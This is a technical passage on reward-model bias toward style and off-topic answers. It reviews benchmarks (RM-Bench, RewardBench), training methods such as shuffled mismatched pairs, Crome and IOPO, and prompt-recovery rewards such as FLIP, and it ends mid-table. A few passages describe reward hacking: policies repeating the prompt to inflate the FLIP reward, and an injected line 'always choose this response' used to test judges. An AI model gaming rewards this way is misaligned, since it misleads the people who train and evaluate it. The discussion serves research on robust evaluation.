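A test can separate two properties more cleanly by including every combination of them. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for style and correctness, using 1,327 prompts that cover chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

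The researchers sort the comparisons into three groups. A comparison is easy if the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for correctness and 2 points for each step up in style. It would get every easy and normal comparison right and every hard one wrong. Accuracy on normal comparisons shows whether a model can detect the error, and the difference between easy and hard accuracy shows how much style influences it.

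The best reward model in the original study scored 70.1% on average but only 46.6% on hard comparisons. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

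Later results are much better. The table combines scores from the original study, *Skywork-Reward-V2* and *Patterning in Practice*. In the last of these, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove style bias by giving some training pairs more weight than others.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
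| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 74.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| The same, with extra training pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

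Hard accuracy can rise because a model relies less on style or because it detects errors better. Reweighting raised hard accuracy by 14 percentage points for the Gemma model but lowered easy accuracy by the same amount, while normal accuracy hardly changed. The reweighted model relied less on style but was no better at detecting errors. SOLAR, which was more accurate on hard comparisons than on easy ones, seems to score plain answers higher. The best Skywork models improved in all three groups, so they must also be better at detecting errors.

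These scores are exceptional even for 2026. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared about twenty judges and reward models in November, and the highest average was 75.7%. The comparison did not include the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

The ordinary Gemma model in the table was trained from the same language model as Lu and colleagues' nine-billion-parameter model, but on different pairs. It scored 42.4% on hard comparisons, which shows that ordinary preference training can leave this language model easily swayed by length and formatting. This makes the first reading of the drift result, a bias towards long answers, more believable.

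RM-Bench barely tests relevance, because none of its incorrect responses is off-topic. These responses contain false statements, wrong solutions, broken code, harmful advice or needless refusals. A scorer could recognise many of the errors without seeing the prompt. The sentence about entanglement, for example, is false whatever the user asked. A reward model could therefore score 93.5% on hard comparisons and still favour an accurate, well-formatted response that answers the wrong question. A developer could easily adapt the design to test relevance by keeping the three styles and replacing the incorrect responses with off-topic ones.

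The styles also need checking, because even the normal comparisons are not perfectly matched for length. In the chat section, concise responses average 40 tokens, while detailed plain ones average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when incorrect.

### Rating fluency and relevance separately

Before blaming a reward model for choosing an answer that drifts from the question, a developer should confirm that the answer is less relevant than the alternative and at least as fluent. A single overall rating can't show both. Even asking raters about relevance and fluency separately may not be enough, because a poor first impression can affect both ratings.

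In their study of AI-like writing, Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, rate fluency and relevance under separate instructions. For fluency, they told it to consider grammar, phrasing and flow, and added "Do not penalize a response for being off-topic", unless this makes the text harder to read. For relevance, they told it to ignore grammar and elegance, and to give 3 out of 5 to an answer that drifts substantially. For each rating, the model wrote a short assessment of both texts before scoring them, and the researchers repeated every comparison with the texts in the opposite order.

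The relevance and fluency ratings diverged. The researchers compared output from chat models, output from the same models with their AI-like style suppressed, and output from base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. With the style suppressed, the chat models still scored 2.2 points higher than the base models on relevance, but only 0.8 points higher on fluency. A judge that gave every text one general mark would have produced similar gaps on both scales.

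The judge's scores are less trustworthy as a measure of how large a difference is. Between ordinary chat models and base models, they differed by 2.8 points on relevance and 1.7 on fluency, while scores from the author who rated a sample by hand differed by 1.0 and 0.9. Both sets of scores favoured the same kind of text, so the judge seems suitable for checking the direction of a difference, with people checking a sample.

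A drift test would need two changes to this procedure. It would have to withhold the user's prompt, which the fluency judge received here, so that an answer's relevance couldn't affect its fluency score. It would also need a third rating, for polish, because the judge's instructions are not to mark a text down for sounding insufficiently polished.

### A drift test in graded doses

A better drift test would start with mild drift and increase it in steps, while keeping length and style the same. Replacing sentences works better than adding them, because adding them makes the answer longer. The invented 35-word versions below all respond to "How often should I water a basil plant on my kitchen windowsill?"

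| Sentences replaced | Answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Water your basil when the top of the soil feels dry. On a sunny windowsill, that usually means every two or three days. In winter, the plant drinks less, so once a week will do." | Full answer |
| One | "Water your basil when the top of the soil feels dry. On a sunny windowsill, that usually means every two or three days. In summer, pick the top leaves first, so new shoots can grow." | Answer with some padding |
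| Two | "Water your basil when the top of the soil feels dry. On a sunny windowsill, its leaves grow thick, glossy and very fragrant. In summer, pick the top leaves first, so new shoots can grow." | A useful hint, but no number of days |
| Three | "Watering matters, but light is what basil needs most of all. On a sunny windowsill, its leaves grow thick, glossy and very fragrant. In summer, pick the top leaves first, so new shoots can grow." | No answer |

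A reward model makes a serious mistake if it splits evenly between the first and last versions, but not if it splits evenly between the first two.

To build the test, a developer could take about 500 harmless prompts with good answers and have a language model write a drifting version of each answer. The same model should then rewrite each drifting version back into a relevant one, and the reward model should compare those two texts, as in RATE. The rewriter will need the original answer, since it can't restore details, such as a watering schedule, that the drifting version left out. The developer should use at least two different rewriters, because Fein and colleagues found that reward models systematically favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models.

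Raters should then confirm that relevance falls at each step while fluency and polish stay level, and the developer should discard prompts where this fails. Most of the cost would be people's time, since the rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

The developer should also make a plain and a polished version at each step. The most important comparison is between the plain full answer and the polished answer with two or three sentences replaced. If the reward model scores the full answer higher when both are plain, but not when the drifting answer is polished, then polish is hiding the drift.

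As a check, the reward model should also score the same texts under a prompt that suits the drifting version, such as "How do I get the best leaves from a basil plant on my windowsill?" The ranking should reverse. If the text about watering still scores higher, the model was scoring something other than relevance.

The resulting curve shows how often the reward model scores the relevant answer higher at each step. With 500 prompts, each point has a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the model gives relevance substantial weight, the rate should be near 50% when one sentence is off-topic and close to 100% when all three are, and the curve for polished drift should lie close to the curve for plain drift.

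## Training on answers taken from other prompts

Ordinary preference pairs rarely include an off-topic response, so one remedy is to add pairs that do. A developer can take a good answer from elsewhere in the dataset, put it under a prompt that it doesn't answer, and mark it as rejected. Nobody has to write or rate anything new, because the dataset already records which prompt each response belongs to. Liu and colleagues, who proved that ordinary pairs cannot always separate quality from length, used this method to build what they call a robust reward model.

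### Shuffling the dataset

These three invented preference pairs show how the method works.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| How often should I water my basil? | "Water it when the top of the soil feels dry, usually every two or three days." | "Just water it regularly." |
| How do I renew my passport? | "Complete the application form, attach two recent photographs and allow several weeks for delivery." | "Use the form." |
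| Why do cats purr? | "Cats usually purr when they are content, but some also purr when they are ill or frightened." | "Usually because they are happy." |

The method makes two shuffled copies of the dataset and lines them up with the original, so every pair gets two random partners. Suppose the basil pair gets the other two pairs in the table. Together they contain six responses, which can form 15 different pairs. One of these is the original basil pair, and the other 14 are new. The method labels the new ones under the basil prompt by two rules:

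| New pair under the basil prompt | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A basil answer and an answer about passports or cats | 8 | The basil answer wins |
| Two answers about passports or cats | 6 | Tie |

Even "Just water it regularly" therefore ranks above the much fuller answer about passports. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still acceptable for its own prompt, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

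The pairs with a winner make response-only features useless on average. Across the whole dataset, each response wins four of these comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. The winners and losers are the same texts, so they have the same average length and number of bullet points. As with the swapped basil answers earlier, a score that ignores the prompt can't get the average loss on these pairs below 0.69. For example, ranking by word count gets only four of the eight basil pairs right.

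### What the ties add

A reward model could fit the pairs with a winner and still favour long answers. Suppose it gives 6 points for matching the prompt and 1 point for length. Under the basil prompt, "Just water it regularly" scores 6 and the long passport answer scores 1. Because the right answer already scores much higher, training barely changes the model, which keeps giving a point for length.

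A tie exposes this preference. Under the basil prompt, the long passport answer scores 1 and "Use the form" scores 0, although neither is any use. The target for a tie is a 50% probability for each response, so the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible outcomes:

tie loss = −½ × [ ln σ(gap) + ln σ(−gap) ].

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 for a gap of 1 and to 1.55 for a gap of 3. Two of the six ties are ordinary preference pairs moved to a wrong prompt, such as the chosen and rejected passport answers. These ties directly penalise the stable score gaps that Mao and colleagues found when they swapped prompts.

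Ties can't remove every preference for length, because a reward model could favour longer answers only when they match the prompt. That rule fits all 14 new pairs. The original pairs also stay in the training data, and the chosen response is longer in about 60% of them. Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the added pairs remove the influence of response-only features on the labels.

### Keeping the pairs that the first model misjudged

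Liu and colleagues started with about 700,000 preference pairs from public datasets, so adding 14 new pairs for each would have given nearly 10 million new pairs. Most would have been too easy to teach a model much, so they first trained an ordinary model and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept only the pairs where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 from the target. Together with the original pairs, these made 2.4 million training examples.

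About a third of the new pairs that were checked survived, but this doesn't mean that the first model often preferred off-topic answers. A pair with a winner survives even if the model gives the right answer a probability of 80%. A tie survives if the model gives either answer a probability of 70% or more. The random half contained about 2.1 million ties, more than the total number of surviving pairs.

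The filter also shifts the data against the first model's biases. If that model favours length, it will misjudge more pairs in which the shorter answer is better, and the filter will keep those pairs. In the final training data, the chosen responses are slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, which helps to offset the bias in the original pairs.

### Better choices, and much shorter ones

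Liu and colleagues used a pairwise model built on Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google language model. It takes the prompt and both responses as input and predicts which response people prefer, instead of scoring each response separately. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
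| Original and added pairs | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

About half of Chat-Hard is near-misses, so the gain there is the best sign that the model learned something about relevance, although the results don't show the near-misses separately. A two-billion-parameter version gained less on Chat-Hard, going from 42.5% to 49.0%.

Reasoning got worse at both sizes. Liu and colleagues suggest that response-only features affect mathematics and code less, so there was less to correct. The smaller share of comparisons between two attempts at the same prompt may also have contributed. These comparisons teach a model to tell a correct proof from a faulty one, but they make up only 29% of the final training examples.

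The researchers then used both models to select responses and to train policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, before and after length correction, and the average response length. ODIN, an alternative method, separates length from quality without using mismatched answers.

| Use and reward model | Win rate | Length-corrected | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
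| Best-of-64, original pairs | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64, added pairs | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO, original pairs | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO, added pairs | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |
| DPO, added pairs without ties | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 |
| DPO, ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |

Most of the improvement comes from shorter answers. With best-of-64, the corrected win rate rose by 22 percentage points, but the uncorrected one rose by only 5. ODIN, which addresses only length, achieved most of the corrected gain in the DPO comparison. It scored 8.39 on MT-Bench, slightly above the 8.31 for the policy trained with the added pairs. None of these tests measures whether the selected answers kept to the question more often.

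Removing the ties made little difference. The corrected win rate fell by less than a point, and the MT-Bench score rose from 8.31 to 8.44. The pairs with a winner already balance response-only features, so the ties may add little.

Liu and colleagues also tested response-only features more directly by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data and retraining both kinds of model. They then added it to a random subset of a policy's responses. In best-of-N selection, the model trained with the added pairs chose responses with this opening less often than the ordinary model did. The method can therefore weaken a shortcut that nobody has identified in advance, which a length penalty can't do.

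### Changing one quality at a time

An answer to a different prompt usually differs from the right answer in almost every respect, so a reward model can't learn from it which differences matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) uses more controlled changes. In its method, Crome, a language model lists five qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy and completeness. The same language model then rewrites each chosen response to make it worse in one quality, and each rejected response to make it better in one. The reward model is trained to prefer the better version in each pair.

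For the watering prompt, a less accurate version of the original answer might be "Water it when the top of the soil feels dry, usually every two or three months". It has the same length and tone as the original, so a reward model has to detect the error to score it lower.

Rewrites can also change other things, such as length, since a more complete answer is usually longer. Crome therefore also takes pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, places each pair under an unrelated prompt, and labels it a tie. After filtering with the same 0.2 threshold, the training set is about 3.5 times its original size, much like that of Liu and colleagues.

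Srivastava and colleagues trained nine-billion-parameter Gemma models on about 60,000 original pairs and compared Crome with their own reproduction of the shuffling method. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model and training | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| Pairwise, shuffled answers | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
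| Pairwise, Crome | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |
| Separate scores, ordinary | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| Separate scores, shuffled answers | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Separate scores, Crome | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

Crome's advantage is mainly in safety and reasoning. On Chat-Hard, Crome and the shuffling method each scored higher in three of the six comparisons across this model and two others. Crome was more robust to changes that shouldn't affect a ranking, such as paraphrases and typos. On a benchmark of such changes, the pairwise Gemma model scored 72.7% with Crome, 64.7% with shuffled answers and 60.0% with ordinary training.

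The ties matter more in Crome than in the shuffling method. Crome did worse on both benchmarks without ties than with any kind of tie the researchers tried. Ties under an unrelated prompt gave the best results on RewardBench overall and on Chat-Hard. Ties that pair a chosen response with a rejected one rewritten to match its quality gave the best results on the robustness benchmark. Crome has no pairs that balance response-only features the way shuffled answers do, which probably explains why it depends on ties.

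Srivastava and colleagues deliberately left pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant answer out of Crome, because they think such pairs teach only a basic idea of relevance. The ties teach a reward model to score all off-topic answers equally, but not to score them below relevant ones. For example, a model could fit all the ties while giving every off-topic answer 10 points and every relevant answer between 0 and 5.

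The rewritten pairs would rule this out if relevance were always one of the five qualities, but the language model chooses the qualities separately for each prompt. In a printed example about global warming, it chose accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Irrelevant detail appears there only as a possible fault in accuracy or conciseness. The Chat-Hard results suggest that the language model's earlier training largely makes up for the times relevance is left out, but a developer who cares about relevance should still add mismatched pairs.

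### Comparing prompts as well as responses

All these pairs compare two responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that Bradley–Terry training can also compare r(x₁, y₁) with r(x₂, y₂), where each response has its own prompt. Such comparisons put the scores for different prompts on a common scale, which same-prompt pairs do not.

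In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to compare responses to different prompts. In one example, a user whose dog is scratching but has no fleas is told that dry skin may be the cause, while a user who wants a chili recipe gets a confused apology. Each response had already lost to a better response to its own prompt. Annotators preferred the reply about the dog because it answered the user's question.

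When both responses had won their ordinary comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still preferred one of them 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, they preferred the one that had lost in 19% of comparisons and called 28% a tie. A rejected response can evidently be better for its prompt than a chosen response is for a different prompt, which supports the assumption that many rejected responses are acceptable.

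Bansal and colleagues then trained policies on a mixture of ordinary and cross-prompt comparisons. ChatGPT judged the policies' outputs against reference answers, and their win rates were 5.2 percentage points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogue. The method could teach relevance if some responses miss their prompts, since these should lose to adequate answers to other prompts. But each response stays with its own prompt, so random comparisons contain no more off-topic answers than the original data. Some comparisons also make little sense, such as when one user asks how to cook fried rice and the other asks how to steal a neighbour's wifi.

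Another method uses two similar prompts and swaps their answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, start with prompts x₁ and x₂, which differ in a few constraints, and their right answers y₁ and y₂. They train a policy to prefer the two matched combinations to the two mismatched ones:

P(matched over mismatched) = σ( r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) − r(x₁, y₂) − r(x₂, y₁) ).

This is the same subtraction that isolated the bonus for matching in the earlier basil scores, so a score that ignores the prompt always predicts 50%.

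The formula can still miss a wrong ranking, as these invented scores show:

| Prompt | Answer about watering | Answer about light |
|---|---|---|
| How often should I water my basil? | 2 | 3 |
| How much light does basil need? | 1 | 6 |

The matched scores add up to 8 and the mismatched ones to 4, so the matched pairing gets a predicted probability of 98% and training changes little. But under the watering prompt, the light answer scores higher than the watering answer. Comparing the two answers separately under each prompt would catch this error.

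Zhang and colleagues' method did better than DPO at following complex instructions. Starting from Qwen2-7B, it scored 59.9% on IFEval, a test of constraints that a program can check, while DPO scored 52.7%. DPO still did worse overall when they gave it the same prompts and answers as separate comparisons, one under each prompt. The combined formula therefore seems to help, but it needs twice as much memory as DPO. These results are about policies following constraints, so they are only indirect evidence about how a reward model would learn relevance.

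Good prompt pairs are hard to write, but *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) avoids some of this work by changing the prompt to suit an existing response. If a user asks for one sentence and the response has two, the method reverses that constraint and keeps the ones the response already satisfies. The response then fits the new prompt but not the original. Relevance is harder to handle this way because a topic has no simple opposite. A developer would instead need a language model to write a prompt that the response answers.

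### Choosing the off-topic answers

How much a reward model learns about relevance depends on how close the rejected answers are to the right one. The table gives some invented rejected answers for the watering prompt.

| Rejected answer | What is enough to reject it |
|---|---|
| How to renew a passport | Noticing that it never mentions basil |
| How much light basil needs | Noticing that it never mentions water |
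| How often to feed basil | Telling feeding from watering |
| How regularly basil needs water | Nothing, because the answer is right |

Random shuffling almost always produces answers like the one about passports. A reward model can reject these by checking for shared words, and may never learn to check whether an answer tells the user what they wanted to know. A policy trained with such a model could earn a high reward by repeating the question's words. Once the reward model scores the prompt's own answer 5 points above the shuffled one, that pair has less than 1% of its maximum influence on training, so adding millions more easy pairs would achieve little.

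Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model to judge image captions. When the rejected captions all came from other images, the scorer reached 99% accuracy on these easy training pairs but did worse on a benchmark than the same model without this training. It had learned to match topics and to rely on length and style. Benchmark results improved when the rejected captions were small edits of the correct caption, such as a red fence changed to blue. Training a text reward model only on randomly mismatched answers could cause the same problem, though this experiment tested captions rather than answers to questions.

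The number of examples mattered much less. Using four times as many pairs, or changing the mixture or order of the rejected captions, changed Li and colleagues' benchmark result by at most 1.4 percentage points. A developer should therefore look for harder examples before adding more easy ones.

Near-miss prompts that are too similar to the original spoil training as well as tests, because the label then teaches the reward model to reject a good response. If people write the chosen answers and a language model writes the rejected ones, the reward model may learn to tell human writing from generated writing. This happened when Li and colleagues trained a scorer to prefer human captions to generated ones. It scored 36% on a benchmark, below chance, and tended to choose captions that described things not in the image. Using the same two answers for both prompts and reversing the preference avoids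 this problem, because each answer is chosen once and rejected once.

Labelling two answers as tied makes more sense when both are unrelated to the prompt than when one is a near-miss. For the watering prompt, advice about overwatering is more useful than advice about passports, so calling them equal would be wrong. A developer who includes both should rank the near-miss above the unrelated answer or leave that pair out.

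The rule that any on-topic answer wins can also produce bad labels. "Water it once a month" would kill the basil, but it is ranked above every answer written for another prompt. The consequences are worse if a user asks for something dangerous. The original pair ranks a refusal above harmful instructions, but the shuffled pair ranks those instructions above a good refusal taken from another prompt. The filter is likely to keep the shuffled pair, because a good first model will score the refusal higher, contrary to the label.

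Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using a safety model or a language model to remove such examples. Accuracy on safety rose in their main experiment but fell by 2.8 percentage points for the pairwise model in the reproduction by Srivastava and colleagues.

It is safer to build the mismatched pairs from chosen responses alone than to include rejected responses as losers. With only chosen responses, each answer wins and loses equally often, and no winner is an answer that people rejected. If rejected responses appeared only as losers, the winners would again be longer and more polished on average, and the reward model would go back to favouring those traits.

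I expect the best mixture to keep the original pairs, add answers taken from similar prompts, and include only a small share of answers taken from random prompts.

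## Scoring an answer by recovering the question from it

One way to score relevance without mismatched training pairs is to have a model read only the answer and guess the prompt. The closer the guess is to the real prompt, the higher the answer scores. For example, a reader who sees only "Water your basil whenever the top of the soil feels dry, usually every two or three days" can guess what the user asked, while the advice about bright light would suggest a different question.

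### Why vague answers score low

Bayes' rule shows what such a score rewards. Write P(y | x) for the probability of response y under prompt x, and P(y) for its average probability over all prompts. The probability that x was the prompt, given the response, is then

P(x | y) = P(x) × P(y | x) / P(y).

P(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the ranking depends on how much more likely a response is under this prompt than in general.

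Suppose one of a thousand equally likely prompts asks how often to water basil. Before we read any answer, the chance that the user chose this prompt is 0.1%. The probabilities below are invented.

| Answer | Probability under the watering prompt | Average over all prompts | Chance that the prompt was about watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It depends on your situation." | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| The watering answer | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 50% |
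| The light answer | 0.001% | 0.0002% | 0.5% |

Under the watering prompt, the vague answer is 20 times as likely as the watering answer. But it is just as likely under any other prompt, so it gives no information about what the user asked. The light answer narrows the subject to basil, so it scores above the vague one. Fluent wording makes a response more likely under every prompt. This raises both P(y | x) and P(y), so the effect largely cancels out.

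*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) applied this reasoning to early neural chatbots, which gave the same few replies to almost everything. When asked "what is your name?", one chatbot gave "I don't know" a higher probability than "My name is Robert". On film dialogue, four stock phrases made up 32% of a chatbot's replies.

The researchers trained a second model on the same conversations with messages and replies swapped, so that it predicted the message from the reply. The chatbot produced a long list of candidate replies, and the researchers reordered the list using both models:

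score = (1 − λ) × log P(reply | message) + λ × log P(message | reply).

The constant λ sets how much weight recovering the message gets. On Twitter conversations, the number of distinct word pairs in the replies rose from 11% to 27% of the total number of words. Human judges, whom the researchers told to prefer specific replies to generic ones, also favoured the system that reordered its replies.

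Reordering worked less well on film dialogue, because the candidate lists contained little except stock phrases. Another version of the score directly penalised replies that were likely regardless of the question. It sometimes selected ungrammatical replies, because the penalty also applied to fluent ones. A developer who uses prompt recovery therefore still needs a separate reward for good writing.

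*Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) later trained its reply generator with the help of a model that predicts the message from the reply, rather than using such a model only to reorder finished replies.

### Guessing the instruction with a small model

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a reward called FLIP. Calculating P(x | y) exactly requires access to a language model's internal probabilities, so FLIP uses a single guess instead. A small general-purpose model reads the response and writes the instruction that would most plausibly have produced it. In a longer conversation, the model is also given the earlier messages. The reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real prompt.

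The overlap measure is called F1. A program first puts both texts into lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Precision is the share of words in the guess that also appear in the prompt, and recall is the share of words in the prompt that also appear in the guess. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The prompt "How often should I water a basil plant on my kitchen windowsill?" has 11 words, not counting the article "a". Suppose the model reads the plain answer, "When the top of the soil is dry. Every 2 or 3 days probably", and guesses "How often should I water my plants?" Six of the seven words in the guess appear in the prompt ("plants" does not match "plant"). Precision is 6/7, or 0.86, recall is 6/11, or 0.55, and F1 is 0.67.

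The table compares this with invented guesses for two of the near-misses from earlier.

| Answer | Guess | Words shared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer about watering | "How often should I water my plants?" | 6 of 7 | 0.67 |
| Polished answer about fertiliser | "How often should I feed my basil plant?" | 7 of 8 | 0.74 |
| Polished answer about light | "How much light does basil need on a windowsill?" | 4 of 8 | 0.42 |

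The fertiliser answer scores higher, although it is about the wrong task. It mentions basil, which the plain answer does not, so the question guessed from it recovers more of the prompt. Confusing "feed" with "water" changes the whole question, but F1 penalises it no more than any other mismatched word.

Margins are small in real cases too. For the prompt about the atomic bomb in RewardBench 2, the guess from the good response is a question about reasons for and against using the weapons. The guess from an off-topic response is a question about changes in American public opinion. The paper's rule gives them F1 scores of about 0.41 and 0.33, respectively, but the paper reports 0.34 and 0.32.

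More sophisticated comparisons did worse. Wang and colleagues tried eight other ways of comparing the guess with the prompt, using guesses from four Qwen3 models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 37.4% with F1, 36.1% with embeddings of individual words, 31.8% with similarity ratings from a 32-billion-parameter language model, and 27.7% with embeddings of whole texts. The researchers suggest that embeddings can make different requests look alike, since "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings.

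### Good at relevance, near chance at everything else

Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on RewardBench 2 with 13 models of up to eight billion parameters. They compared it with three ways of using the same models as judges. Choosing at random would score 25%.

| Method | Focus | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rates each response | 19.5% | 16.4% | 12.2% | 21.2% |
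| Judge picks the best of four | 27.3% | 19.5% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Judge compares two at a time | 24.2% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 17.5% |
| FLIP | 59.6% | 27.9% | 23.3% | 27.2% |

FLIP scored more than twice as high as the best judging method on Focus, the test of off-topic answers, but it scored close to chance on the other three tests. This is expected, because an answer with a wrong date or a faulty calculation still reveals the question. A constraint such as avoiding the letter "u" is also hard to infer from a response that satisfies it.

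Most of the judges' scores are below 25% because the researchers counted ties and unreadable verdicts as errors. When they left out unusable outputs, the best judging method scored 40.8% on Focus and FLIP scored 61.3%. Format failures therefore account for roughly a third of FLIP's lead. On the other three tests, FLIP ranged from 0.5 points behind the best judging method to 2.2 points ahead of it.

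The advantage also tends to shrink as models improve. With Qwen3-32B, FLIP scored 76.3% on Focus, compared with 56.2% for the best judging method. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 75.0% and 73.4%. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that small models may be better at writing a plausible instruction than at judging a response.

FLIP performs worse than a good trained reward model. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 79.5% on Focus, higher than FLIP achieved with any model in the paper, including Claude Sonnet 4, although the two scoring rules treat format failures slightly differently. The Skywork series needed 26 million preference pairs, whereas FLIP needs none. Wang and colleagues recommend a trained reward model where one exists for the task, and FLIP where there is no preference data.

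Adding judges' votes to FLIP made it worse. A majority vote of FLIP and the three judging methods scored only 32.5% on Focus, because the small judges were wrong often enough to outvote FLIP when it was right.

### Selecting and training with FLIP

Wang and colleagues also tested FLIP as a way to select responses. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from an eight-billion-parameter policy and kept the one with the highest reward. Selecting with FLIP gave better responses than selecting with the judging methods on all four benchmarks they tried. On IFEval, which checks whether responses meet exact constraints, accuracy with FLIP rose from 54.0% with one response to 62.5% with 16.

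Measuring the overlap between the prompt and the response directly, without first guessing an instruction, lowered accuracy on IFEval to 52.3%. The gain therefore came from guessing the instruction and not just from shared vocabulary.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter policy on 12,000 prompts from real users. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 62.3% before training to 64.9% with FLIP as the reward, and to 64.1% when the same four-billion-parameter model judged the responses instead. The benchmarks cover reasoning, science, mathematics and exact constraints, and do not show whether the policy's answers to open questions became more relevant.

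### Answers that repeat the question

A policy could exploit this kind of reward by repeating the prompt. The response "You asked how often to water a basil plant on your kitchen windowsill, and many gardeners wonder about this" would score highly without answering the question.

Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a paraphrase of the prompt into one rejected response. FLIP became less accurate but still did better than the judges, which were instead tested with inserted commands such as "always choose this response". The researchers did not test word-for-word copying because they consider it easy to detect.

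They also checked whether training with FLIP had taught the policy to repeat prompts. The table shows the share of its responses that did so on IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions.

| Kind of repetition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, word for word | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Part of the prompt, word for word | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt | 34.3% | 35.3% |

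Training did not encourage repeating the prompt, at least in this one run of 400 steps. But about a third of responses already paraphrased the prompt, so repetition is common enough to affect scores even if no policy learns to exploit it.

Search agents are language models that look things up in several steps before answering. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) rewarded them when a second model could recover the user's question from a record of the search. An agent's queries often repeat the question's wording, which can weaken the reward because the second model could then recover the question even if the search had found nothing useful.

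The trained agents averaged 54.5% accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks when the record included the queries as written. Replacing the names in the queries with labels such as "location" raised this to 60.6%. An and colleagues also left the agent's final answer out of the record, because final answers tend to restate the question. Including both the final answer and the unmasked queries gave 56.1%.

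A developer who wants to score the answer itself cannot leave it out, and masking names would remove "basil" from answers that need the word. It may work better to first delete any sentence that only restates the prompt, then have the model guess the question.

### Putting the recovery error into the loss

Lu and colleagues recover the prompt's embedding instead of its words, and use the result to train a reward model. Their linear decoder takes the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the response and predicts a language model's embedding of the prompt.

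The researchers trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, one from an existing dataset and three from large language models. Responses to the same prompt share its subject but differ in style, so the decoder makes the smallest average error when it relies on the features the responses share.

The recovery error s is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one. Lu and colleagues call it a semantic alignment score, but lower values mean better alignment. They add it to the usual Bradley–Terry loss, where r is the reward, c marks the chosen response and r in the subscript marks the rejected one:

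loss = −ln σ( (r_c − r_r) + k × (s_c − s_r) ).

The constant k sets how much the recovery error counts. In the example from the first section, the chosen response scored 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, a gap of 1.5. The table shows what happens when the new term subtracts or adds 1.

| Chosen response's recovery error | New term | Value inside σ | Loss | Strength of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
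| Lower than the rejected response's | −1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Equal | 0 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Higher | +1 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

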